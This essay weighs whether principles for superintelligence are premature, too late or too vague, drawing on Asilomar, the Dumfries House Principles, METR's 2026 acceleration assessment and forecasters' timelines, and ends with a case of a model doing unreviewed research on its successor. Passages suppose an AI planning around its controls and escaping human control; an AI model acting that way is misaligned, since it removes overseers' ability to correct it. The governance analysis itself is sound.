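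One reply is that the benefits of AI can be shared without sharing the system itself. A dividend from a wealth fund is no more useful for building a weapon than any other money, and a finished vaccine is much safer to distribute than the model that designed it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes two countries whose AI agents are working on a vaccine for the same new disease. The agents could collaborate without handing over sensitive genetic information by using techniques that let computers calculate jointly on data that neither side reveals.

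This works well for income and results, and it undermines the claim that safety requires a few companies to keep all the gains. But countries that receive only money and finished products remain dependent on the countries that send them. A share of the income is a poor substitute for the ability to build AI if a government wants its scientists to set their own research priorities.

Developers can also let people use a system without giving them a copy. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and cut off accounts. This makes wide access much safer, though filters fail and a determined user may get through. The developer or its government can also cut off a whole country for reasons unrelated to safety.

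Supporters of wider access add that exclusion is also risky. A country that can't get AI through an agreement has more reason to build its own and less reason to accept anyone's safety rules. And if only a few companies or states have the most capable systems, nobody else may be able to resist them. These are good arguments for giving many countries access to AI for medicine, education and cyber defence, but weaker ones for giving everyone the most dangerous capabilities, because having many more potential attackers does not protect anyone from a pandemic.

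Nuclear power is the usual precedent for offering access to a technology in exchange for restraint. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and in return were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology, subject to inspection. Most of them have kept to it. But India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada could stop cooperating, but it couldn't take back the reactor. Similarly, a developer that provides AI from its own servers can withdraw it at any time, but it can't take back a model's weights once it has handed them over.

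## Is it too early, or too late, to write principles for superintelligence?

A developer can't take back a model's weights once they are released, so drafters have a good reason to agree on norms before anyone builds a superintelligence. Since before the Asilomar conference, critics have replied that nobody knows enough to do this well. In 2026, others began to complain that general principles had come too late.

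### Reasons to wait

The simplest argument for waiting is that nobody can write safety rules for a machine without knowing how it works. Engineers can write rules for steam boilers because they know where boilers burst. In 2017 nobody knew how a superintelligence would be built or whether anyone could inspect its goals. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars.

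Blue and Hogan made a version of this argument in 2024 when they compared the two Asilomar conferences. The biologists who met in 1975 discussed laboratory safety, which they understood, while those at the AI conference speculated about largely unknown dangers. Paul Berg thought the earlier meeting had succeeded because the participants kept to plausible risks that technical experts could address.

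The comparison also supports writing principles early. The biologists did not know whether recombinant organisms were dangerous, so they recommended physical and biological barriers that would keep an organism in the laboratory whatever it turned out to do. Similarly, a rule that operators must be able to shut down an AI system doesn't depend on how the system works. But a superintelligent system, unlike bacteria, could plan a way around the controls on it.

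Other critics say the concept is too poorly defined. In their 2023 response to the pause letter, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues objected to phrases such as "human-competitive intelligence" and "powerful digital minds", which they said credited software with a will of its own. *SHOULD WE BAN ARTIFICIAL SUPERINTELLIGENCE?* (Bhatti, 2025) summarises a more practical objection, which Dean Ball made in a debate with Max Tegmark. Ball imagined a future GPT-7 that solves mathematical problems left unsolved for centuries, writes better code than any engineer and speeds up AI research, yet threatens nobody. He argued that a broad definition of superintelligence would ban this system, while one narrow enough to allow it might ban nothing.

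Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This is a good defence of a principle but a weaker one of a law, which has to define its terms. Britain's Parliament had to choose an age in the Factory Act of 1833, which was nine for most textile mills, and age is much easier to measure than intelligence. In the debate, Tegmark suggested that a regulator could avoid defining superintelligence by asking a company to show that its system, however intelligent, will not escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons.

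Critics have most often made the argument about present harms. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, wrote in 2016 that the threats had already arrived for people who face discrimination. Dan Weld made a milder version of the argument in 2017, when he said in a comment on the Asilomar principles that he worried more about jobs and terrorists. Blue and Hogan list harms that researchers had documented by 2024, including surveillance, racism and sexism in automated systems, and damage to the environment. They add that policies to address these harms already exist. If so, legislators will probably do more good by spending their time on those policies than by discussing machines that nobody has built. Talk of distant dangers also suits AI companies, because it takes attention away from what their products do now.

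Mary-Anne Williams of the University of New South Wales, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, argued in Asia Times that efforts to manage AI had for years dealt with bias, privacy and jobs while neglecting AI companies' stated goal of building superintelligence. The early collections of principles support this, since most of the texts in them left out superintelligence. But the pause letter and the statement on extinction risk got far more publicity in 2023 than most guidelines on bias ever did.

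Finally, early norms can preserve a mistake. Blue and Hogan say the Asilomar principles helped set the agenda for later frameworks and rest on two assumptions: that AI will become superintelligent, and that it will benefit everyone if people govern it correctly. Drafters who borrow the clauses may borrow the assumptions too. An early statement can also damage later ones. Mowshowitz was at first glad that the pause letter of March 2023 existed, although he thought it too flawed to sign. He now says he was wrong to be glad, because opponents have used the letter ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, including people who never wanted a pause.

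### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, jobs, factories and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the early 1900s that considered dust from untarred roads cars' most serious problem. A government that relied on the commission would have tarred the roads without addressing crashes or exhaust fumes.

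The dilemma explains why both complaints about timing can be partly right, but it does not settle which mistake is worse. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, and non-binding principles do well by this standard. The OECD revised its principles five years after adopting them. The US government began to relax its rules on recombinant DNA in 1978, two years after issuing them, as the feared accidents did not happen.

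Ball would rather let society learn from experience. Courts would make developers pay for the harm they cause, companies would agree on voluntary standards, and governments would regulate specific uses as problems appeared. Tegmark accepts that fire codes and seat belts came about this way. He says it worked because each accident left most people alive to learn from it, and a superintelligence that escaped human control might not. If he is right about the danger, society can't resolve the dilemma in the usual way, by waiting for evidence and accepting that change will be harder.

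### What early clauses cost

Supporters of early principles also say that a conditional clause restricts almost nothing if the condition never arises. Mowshowitz notes that the loudest critics of the 2025 Statement did not expect superintelligence within the next few years. If their forecasts were right, a reasonable version of the ban would have stopped nothing in the meantime. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter but doubted that even AGI was near. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought large language models were heading for a technological dead end. Someone who holds that view would lose little from a ban on what the models might become.

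Ball answers that the ban would affect ordinary research long before anyone built a superintelligence. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he did not see how existing work could continue under the words "until proven safe". A researcher can't always predict which experiment will produce a much more capable system, so a cautious regulator might stop all experiments.

A conditional clause therefore imposes little burden now only if its trigger is far from current technology. A ban that applies only once a system is superintelligent would leave today's laboratories alone, but it might take effect after the system was already beyond control. An earlier trigger gives more protection but restricts more work. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has a very early trigger. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence'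 ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), it would forbid systems with any of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, including the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors said that current models can do this. If they are right, the bill would ban products that companies now sell.

The other main reason to start early is that institutions take years to build. American biologists warned about the risks of recombinant DNA in 1973, and the government issued guidelines in 1976. That was quick, partly because a single agency could withhold research grants from anyone who ignored the guidelines. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, opened in 1957, nearly four years after President Eisenhower proposed it. Suppose a similar body for AI would take five years to set up. If superintelligence arrived in 2040, governments could wait until 2035 to begin,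 but if it arrived in 2030, they should have begun in 2025. Starting ten years too early would waste some salaries and might produce an agency designed for the wrong technology, while starting five years too late would leave governments without inspectors when they needed them.

### The speed of AI research in late 2026

These arguments all depend on how near superintelligence is, and the evidence on that changed a great deal in 2026. The most careful measurement is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team studied Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

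METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

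The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. A year's progress at the old pace would take nearly 11 months at the low end and about four at the high end. When METR included models from other laboratories, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders can't check the result properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

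Figures from the companies support the same conclusion. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's report that Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February. Over a single summer, the tenth of OpenAI researchers who relied most on AI went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 worth a day. Both figures measure how much the companies use AI for research, but not how much the research has improved.

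In a companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This is a problem for anyone who relies on conditional clauses. If people with months of privileged access can't be sure whether a condition has been met, a government with less access could easily miss it.

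### How far forecasters disagree

Forecasters disagree about what comes next. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, published his own forecast in November. That month he also interviewed Paul Christiano, a researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), and hosted a debate that included Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The sceptic Nathan Lambert had published *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) in October.

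| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | More than a 50% chance, before 2029, of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert |
| Paul Christiano | Without a slowdown, a one in three chance within a year of superintelligence able to overthrow the government |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | A 10% to 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years; full automation most likely around 2040 |
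| Nathan Lambert | Superhuman engineering within a few years, but not general superintelligence |

Kokotajlo and Erdil differ mainly over whether better software alone could drive an explosion. In this scenario, a laboratory has a fixed number of chips, and AI finds ways to use them more efficiently, which produces better AI, which finds further efficiencies. Kokotajlo thinks this loop would more likely than not run for a long time before slowing down. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for much confidence.

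Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind mainly because of mathematics, where an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward) in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful new questions. Patel replies that AI research needs such questions less than mathematics does, because a laboratory mainly wants to know whether a new training method works. Lambert also expects AI to make experiments much easier, but doubts that this will make the models very different in kind.

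People who use AI at work are often less impressed by it than forecasters are. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers a reader who uses AI every day and sees nothing like what the essay describes. Patel accepts that the models still lack basic abilities to learn on the job, which limits their use in most offices. They could still transform AI research before they can do most other work, so a reader's experience at the office is not a very good guide to how they will affect that research.

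Forecasts vary widely, but even the cautious ones are high by the standards of public policy. Erdil's lower figure is a one in ten chance within three years, less time than the nuclear inspectorate took to open. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed civilisation needs a workable plan in either case.

### What the evidence changes

The argument from unknown designs has weakened the most. AI is already speeding up AI research, and METR has tried to measure the effect, so drafters no longer have to imagine it. They can write a rule about how much research a company may automate, or what it must report, without knowing the design of the system that the research eventually produces. The argument still applies to that final system, particularly if AI designs it with methods that no human researcher has thought of.

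The argument that superintelligence distracts from present harms relied on two claims, that superintelligence is distant and that attention is scarce. Critics could reasonably make the first claim in 2017, but it is hard to defend now that a sceptic at Google DeepMind gives superintelligence up to a 20% chance in three years. The second claim still holds, and forecasts cannot settle how a parliament should divide its time between faked videos and superintelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for an AI agency and can see arguments for a pause, still complains in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that the bill deals with hypothetical dangers to the exclusion of current ones.

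Superintelligence has become harder to define. In 2025, Ball imagined a GPT-7 whose mathematical ability was one sign that it might count as superintelligent. A year later, AI had solved a mathematical problem of the kind Ball had imagined, but Patel still did not think superintelligence had arrived. AI is improving so unevenly that a system can be far above human level in one field and unreliable in another, which makes any single threshold hard to defend.

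The worry about locking in mistakes also remains, and rapid progress makes it more serious because clauses go out of date sooner. Asilomar's principle 22, which covers systems "designed to" improve themselves, already fits current practice badly. This does little damage in a text that anyone can ignore or revise, but it would do much more in a statute.

### Too late for general principles?

Some people now draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and argues that the answers people are waiting for will come too late to help. After world leaders called for restraint at the United Nations in September, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their general calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions.

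The people behind the Dumfries House Principles also spoke as if time was short. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, called the principles "timely", the Associated Press reported. Demis Hassabis warned that the window for getting the science right "is only getting shorter", and King Charles said "we have little time to lose" and hoped for faster implementation. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the leaders of the G20 countries to ratify an agreement on AI in November 2027. Christiano gave his one in three odds in mid-November 2026 for the following year, which implies about a one in three chance that the event the leaders want to prevent would happen before they meet.

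However, a specific rule isn't necessarily faster to agree on than a general principle. The drafters at Dumfries House agreed on ten general statements in under three months, and a precise text would probably have taken longer. Specific requests can also fail. The Decoder concludes that the 2023 pause letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

Under Aguirre's proposal, which Marcus quotes, developers could build systems beyond the current frontier only if they demonstrated "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had sufficient control. This rule is much clearer than a call for prudence, but it needs an authority that does not exist yet, and people who have not agreed on general principles will find it hard to set one up. General principles come too late if their drafters treat them as the finished product. They are still useful as a first step, provided that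 specific rules follow within months on Christiano's forecast, or within several years on Erdil's.

### Is a ban premature?

Someone can think it is time to write principles and still consider a prohibition premature. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, and one argument in the debate with Kokotajlo was that after a pause now, "people still won't understand what's at stake". Timing matters because a pause uses up political support that may be hard to win again. Researchers would probably also learn more from six months with a nearly dangerous system than with a weaker one.

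In Britain, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Burnham in September to back a bill by the MP Alex Sobel that would ban superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Marcus argues that a permanent American ban would guarantee that the United States fell behind. Ball fears that any body strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban would have almost unchecked power. On China, Tegmark argues that the government values control too much to allow a technology it could not control.

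Supporters of a ban say that waiting for better evidence means waiting for an accident. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), the campaigner Andrea Miotti urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Katja Grace argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that too much regulation would delay some benefits, while too little could be catastrophic. Grace also thinks that people would be unlikely to forget a valuable technology, so a halt would not last for ever.

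The argument about stakes is persuasive if a ban would work and could be lifted. Ball disputes that it would work, and whether it could be lifted is less certain than Grace suggests. After Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the country closed its last reactors in 1990 and has had none since. Italy could buy electricity from France, but under a worldwide ban on superintelligence, no country would have any to sell. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from the printing press to the mobile phone, had ever met the Statement's two conditions in advance.

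Some proposals fall in between. The AI Futures Project proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Christiano wants the laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, since China could otherwise steal a superintelligence halfway through its development. Ending this pause would not require a public vote or a scientific consensus on control.

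Critics of a ban also disagree about what is wrong with it. Ball said in 2025 that the Statement's words about proving safety worried him, and that he would have kept quiet if it had simply opposed superintelligence forever. Marcus objects to the American bill because its ban is permanent unless Congress repeals it. He would prefer Aguirre's conditional wording, which gives companies a standard to aim for. Tegmark models such a standard on the rule that nuclear operators must show that a meltdown is likely less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate that risk because they know how reactors fail, but nobody can yet do the same for a superintelligence, so it is unclear how long a conditional ban would last.

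## Are the statements too vague to guide a decision?

Critics usually use "vague" for three different faults in principles statements: undefined terms, missing thresholds and no guidance on what to do when principles conflict. Hardly any of these statements contain a number, unlike the nuclear standard that Tegmark wants to copy.

Asilomar's principle 23 refers to "widely shared ethical ideals", but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* page doesn't define the term or list the ideals. They probably include honesty and, in many countries, obedience to God. A developer can't check whether it complies with the principle until somebody decides which ideals count. The Statement on Superintelligence is similarly vague about "strong public buy-in", because it doesn't specify which public it means or how to measure that public's support.

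Some clauses are clear in meaning but set no threshold. Principle 21 requires efforts to reduce a risk to be "commensurate" with its expected impact, but doesn't specify how much to spend. A 0.1% chance of extinction, for instance, amounts to 8 million expected deaths. A budget of $1 billion to prevent them comes to $125 per expected death. American regulators value a life at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules, which would put the loss at over $100 trillion, most of a year's world output. The word "strict" in principle 22 also has no defined threshold.

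The seventh of the Dumfries House Principles, that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", has no rule for when these aims conflict. Suppose a developer discovers that a certain phrasing gets past its model's safeguards against helping with weapons. Publishing the discovery would be transparent but would help attackers, while hiding it would be safer for a time but would mislead customers. Defining "safe" and "transparent" more precisely would not settle which should take priority.

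Vague wording can still guide decisions if somebody has the authority to interpret it. In 1830 a Massachusetts court told trustees to manage other people's money as "men of prudence" manage their own, a standard no more precise than a call for prudence in developing frontier AI. But beneficiaries could sue, and each judgment gave later trustees another example of what prudence meant. Principles statements almost never have a court or similar body to interpret them.

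### The comparison with medicine

Doctors have used broad principles for decades. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four in a 1979 textbook: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) noted that many AI principles had converged on a similar set. The EU's expert group, for example, proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The resemblance gave AI ethics some credibility at first, but Mittelstadt argued that principles may not work as well in AI development because it lacks four things that medicine has.

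Medicine has a common aim. Doctor and patient both want the patient to get better, and the doctor has a fiduciary duty to act in the patient's interests. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. When a company sells software for sentencing criminals or pricing insurance, its customers' aims may be quite different from those of the defendants or policyholders. The company's main fiduciary duty is to its shareholders, and managers press developers to cut costs. Ethical decisions therefore become a competition between interests. Mittelstadt argues that although hospitals have budgets too, strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients' welfare to profit.

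Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, was paternalistic, and later versions gave patients more say. Some of medicine's most important rules followed abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 was a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 was a response to research such as the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines and may never see the people their work affects. The codes of their largest professional associations, the IEEE and the ACM, are short and theoretical compared with medicine's.

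Third, medicine has tested methods for turning principles into practice. Doctors follow hospital policies and precedents that ethics committees and professional bodies have worked out over many years, and rarely reason from a principle such as "justice". AI developers have no proven equivalent. Mittelstadt adds that agreeing on a principle does not mean agreeing on the rules that people derive from it. If 84 organisations endorse fairness and one engineer interprets it as equal error rates, the organisations have not endorsed that interpretation.

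Finally, medicine has strong legal and professional accountability. A negligent doctor can lose a licence or be sued, while the laws that applied to AI developers in 2019 varied by sector and covered only part of their work.

Mittelstadt concludes that agreement on AI principles hides deep political disagreement. Words such as "fairness" and "dignity" are examples of what the philosopher W. B. Gallie, in 1956, called essentially contested concepts. People interpret them differently because of their political and moral beliefs, so a definition can't settle the disagreement. It reappears when developers have to build a system, and they then settle it as they see fit. At best, the ambiguity lets people adapt a principle to local conditions, but Mittelstadt warns against mistaking "high-level compromise" for real consensus.

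The argument fits clauses on superintelligence less well than clauses on fairness. "Extinction" is not a contested concept, and AI executives have the same interest in survival as everyone else. People who sign a clause about catastrophic risk disagree mainly about how likely the catastrophe is and who should bear the burden of caution. The argument is also slightly weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Their directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns, although only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so.

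Mittelstadt's point about history is more worrying for superintelligence. Medicine learned slowly from its failures. The Tuskegee study continued for 25 years after the Nuremberg Code, until a newspaper exposed it in 1972. Developers who lost control of a superintelligence might not be able to correct their mistake and try again.

### The same word with different meanings

The best evidence that people can agree on words without agreeing on what they mean comes from Jobin and colleagues, whose scoping review mapped the contents of 84 documents. They labelled passages with codes such as "explainability", "equity" and "redress", then grouped the codes into eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

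Issuers agreed less about what the principles meant. They disagreed about how to interpret a principle, why it mattered, whom or what it covered and how to carry it out. On transparency, some wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted them to disclose a system's limitations, their investments in AI or just their use of AI. Their reasons included preventing harm, meeting legal requirements and winning trust. A company could satisfy one document by telling customers they are talking to a bot, yet do almost nothing that another document requires.

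The count probably makes the agreement look stronger than it is. Jobin and colleagues' category of justice and fairness includes freedom from bias, diversity, access to AI and the right to challenge a decision, so a document about biased data and a document about compensation would both count towards the 68. Such a broad category is a sensible way to map a large collection, but the count does not mean that 81% of issuers want the same thing.

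Two precise definitions of fairness can conflict, even when everyone is discussing bias. Suppose a court uses a program to predict which defendants will commit another crime, and one group reoffends at a higher rate than another.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Labelled high risk but do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
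| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled | 20% (10 of 50) | 5% (4 of 80) |

The program's high-risk label is correct 80% of the time in both groups, which seems fair in one sense, and the program catches 80% of the reoffenders in each. But a person in group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get the label as someone in group B who would not reoffend. In 2016 Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, proved that such conflicts are unavoidable when the groups' reoffending rates differ, unless the predictions are perfect. A developer who promises fair software therefore has to choose which kind of unfairness to accept.

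### Tensions between principles

A list of principles that endorses two conflicting values is little help to anyone who has to choose between them. Jess Whittlestone and three colleagues at Cambridge argued in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019) that drafters should write such conflicts down. They use the word "tension" for cases where people seem to have to give up one important value or goal to get another. Their examples include using personal data to improve services while respecting privacy, and using automation to make life more convenient while preserving people's dignity.

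In a longer report for the Nuffield Foundation that year, Whittlestone and colleagues also separated true dilemmas from those that better technology or more money could remove, and from false dilemmas with an overlooked third option. The developer that discovered a weakness in its safeguards may have such an option. It could tell a regulator at once and the public after fixing the problem, as software companies often do with security flaws.

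The tension between the first two Dumfries House headlines is harder to avoid. The first is that AI is "an essential engine of human progress", and the second is that prudence at the frontier is common sense. If a careful developer holds back a model for six months, and the model would have helped find a cancer drug, some patients may get the drug six months late. Someone has to decide whether the extra safety is worth the delay.

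Drafters could settle this by saying whether safety or benefits come first. In the Ditchley Foundation's launch announcement, George Osborne of OpenAI said developers must ensure "safety sets the pace of progress". That is clearer than any of the ten headlines, but it was a comment for the press release. The Statement on Superintelligence does put safety first, since the benefits would have to wait until scientists agreed that the system was safe.

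Whittlestone's approach also has limits. Naming a tension between two principles does not resolve it, and drafters who could not agree on a ranking might not agree on a list of tensions either. But naming the tension would still make it harder for a company to pretend that it had followed both principles in full.

### Should a new model do its own research?

In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, Piper (2026) writes that OpenAI and Anthropic intend AI to soon do most of the work of developing better AI. Eventually, people would only read the results. A company on this path has to decide when a new model may start work on its successor, and the three texts below are all relevant to that decision.

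Imagine a frontier developer that has just finished training a model much better at AI research than its predecessor. The managers are considering three plans:

- Plan A: The model starts today. It designs experiments, runs them and builds the successful changes into its successor, and nobody reviews the changes.
- Plan B: Researchers study the model for 14 days. It then starts the same work, but a person must approve each change.
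- Plan C: The model works for customers and does no research on making AI more capable.

Asilomar's principle 22 covers systems "designed to recursively self-improve", so the managers must first decide whether theirs is one. If the system is the model alone, they can argue that they designed it as a general assistant, but if it also includes the software that lets the model run experiments and train a successor, they clearly designed it for self-improvement.

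Which plans count as self-improvement also depends on how the term is defined. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) reserves it for an AI system that proposes, carries out, evaluates and integrates changes "without human involvement". That definition covers Plan A but not Plan B. If the term means any AI work on AI that makes each round faster than the last, it covers both.

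Suppose the managers accept that principle 22 applies. Plan A has no safety or control measures, so the principle forbids it. Plan B has a waiting period and human approval, but the managers can't tell whether these are "strict". If the model proposes 400 changes a day, one reviewer working eight hours has 72 seconds for each. Ten reviewers would have 12 minutes per change, which may still not be enough to understand a change that took the model hours to work out. The principle contains no minimum, and nobody has the job of setting one.

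The Statement on Superintelligence, by contrast, calls for a prohibition, presumably by governments, so a developer that followed it now would do so voluntarily. The managers would have to ask whether the research counts as developing superintelligence. A company that has announced superintelligence as its goal can hardly deny that it does, while a company that only wants a better coding assistant has a stronger case, although its research could still lead to superintelligence. If the prohibition applies, it rules out Plan A and Plan B, because no safeguard is enough until both conditions hold.

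The vagueness of those two conditions makes no difference for now. Experts disagree too widely about the danger for anyone to claim a broad scientific consensus on safety, and most American adults in the institute's poll opposed building superintelligence without proof that it is safe. The missing thresholds would matter if, say, 75% of the relevant scientists came to think it could be built safely and 55% of the public supported building it. Supporters could then say that both conditions were met, opponents could deny it, and nothing in the text would show who was right.

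In Thesis9's list of the Dumfries House Principles, Principle 2 is "Prudence at the frontier is common sense". The new model is at the frontier, so the principle applies. Most people would call Plan A imprudent, but a manager who believes that a careless rival is a month behind could argue that hurrying is prudent. The Associated Press reports that developers must also address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks". Either cancelling Plan A or just holding a meeting about it could count as addressing them.

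Like Osborne, another contributor, Demis Hassabis went further than the headlines did and came closer to excluding Plan A. According to Thesis9, he argued at the launch that AI should be a tool for science and human progress rather than an unaccountable, fully autonomous entity.

| Text | Plan A: start today, no review | Plan B: wait 14 days, then approve each change | Plan C: no capabilities research |
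|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principle 22 | Forbidden, if the system counts as "designed" to self-improve | Open: depends on what is "strict" | Permitted |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Forbidden, if the research counts as developing superintelligence | Forbidden on the same reading | Permitted |
| Dumfries House principle 2 | Open, though hard to defend | Probably permitted | Permitted |

All three texts allow the most cautious plan, but the managers hardly needed the texts to know that plan was acceptable. Asilomar and the Statement rule out Plan A only if the managers interpret the wording cautiously, and managers who want to go ahead can choose an interpretation that allows it.

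On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced a more precise rule: for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei says the delay prevents a new model from immediately improving the next one and gives researchers more time to study it. The rule would delay Plan A until day 15 and allow Plan B to go ahead unchanged.

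Even under this rule, managers might disagree about what some research is "aimed at", because a tool that finds errors in training code could serve both safety and capability. From day 15, the rule would also permit Plan A's complete lack of review. If a company trained a frontier model every three months, the newest model would be unavailable for capabilities research about 15% of the time, but the company could continue that research with older models.

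Amodei could be specific because he was writing about his own company and did not need the approval of 90% of a conference. But having few authors doesn't guarantee precision. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a ceiling on superintelligence the same day without giving an initial limit, so the managers could not apply it to any of the three plans.

### In defence of broad wording

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1995 that people can often agree on what to do without agreeing on why, and called this an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, one person may want an off-switch on powerful AI because it could kill everyone, and another because a faulty system could cut off people's welfare payments. They can support the same rule without settling which danger is more serious. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed in 2021 that researchers concerned with present harms and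 those concerned with distant ones should cooperate on AI policy in this way.

This defence works well for the off-switch rule in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, because the rule's supporters agree on an action even though they disagree about the reasons for it. It is weaker for Asilomar's principle 23, whose supporters agree on the phrase "widely shared ethical ideals" but may disagree about every action it requires.

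Sunstein also recognised the second kind of agreement and thought it could be valuable, especially in constitutions. People can adopt a right to free speech before they agree about libel or hate speech. But a constitution also sets up courts and legislatures to work out the details, whereas the Asilomar group created no body to decide what its ideals were.

Another defence of broad wording is that it outlasts technical change. The 2023 pause letter set a precise threshold, systems more powerful than GPT-4, that would now cover many ordinary products. Asilomar's requirement that safety efforts be in proportion to the risk has lasted better than its phrase about systems designed to improve themselves. King Charles also allowed for change when he said that the Dumfries House Principles could never be the final word on such a fast-moving subject.

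A precise rule can also last. For example, "The operator must be able to shut the system down within a minute" doesn't depend on how the system works. If a rule needs a number that will go out of date, drafters can put the number in an annex and revise it every year.

Supporters also value a shared text because, as Thesis9 points out, critics can cite it against a company that endorsed it. This works well only if the clause is specific enough for critics to show that the company broke it. For example, a journalist can show that a company offers no way to appeal to a person, but has to win an argument about what prudence requires before showing that a company was imprudent.

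### The Dumfries House "practical implications"

Each of the ten headlines in the Dumfries House text comes with a set of "practical implications", Thesis9 reports, citing Politico. Under the headline on accountability, anyone facing a very serious decision in which AI played a part should have a person to appeal to, in areas including health, justice, education and security. Children and vulnerable adults should also have particular protection from manipulation by AI.

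The Dumfries House clause on appeals is much more useful than its headline, "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". A British case from 2020 illustrates how it might work. After the government cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set grades. The model lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed, and pupils could not appeal directly. The government abandoned the results within days. If the regulator had used AI and followed the clause, each pupil would have had a person to appeal to, because education is on the list and a grade that decides a university place is clearly consequential.

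The list of areas therefore does much to clarify the undefined terms, but it sets no thresholds. In Thesis9's account, there is no deadline for the appeal, so a pupil who wins in December may already have lost a university place in September. There is also no requirement that the person who hears the appeal can see the AI's reasons or overrule them. The EU's data protection law is more specific about what people can ask for. In some automated decisions, it gives them the right to human intervention, to state their view and to contest the decision. But that right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The Dumfries House clause sounds broader, since AI can be involved in a decision that a person formally makes.

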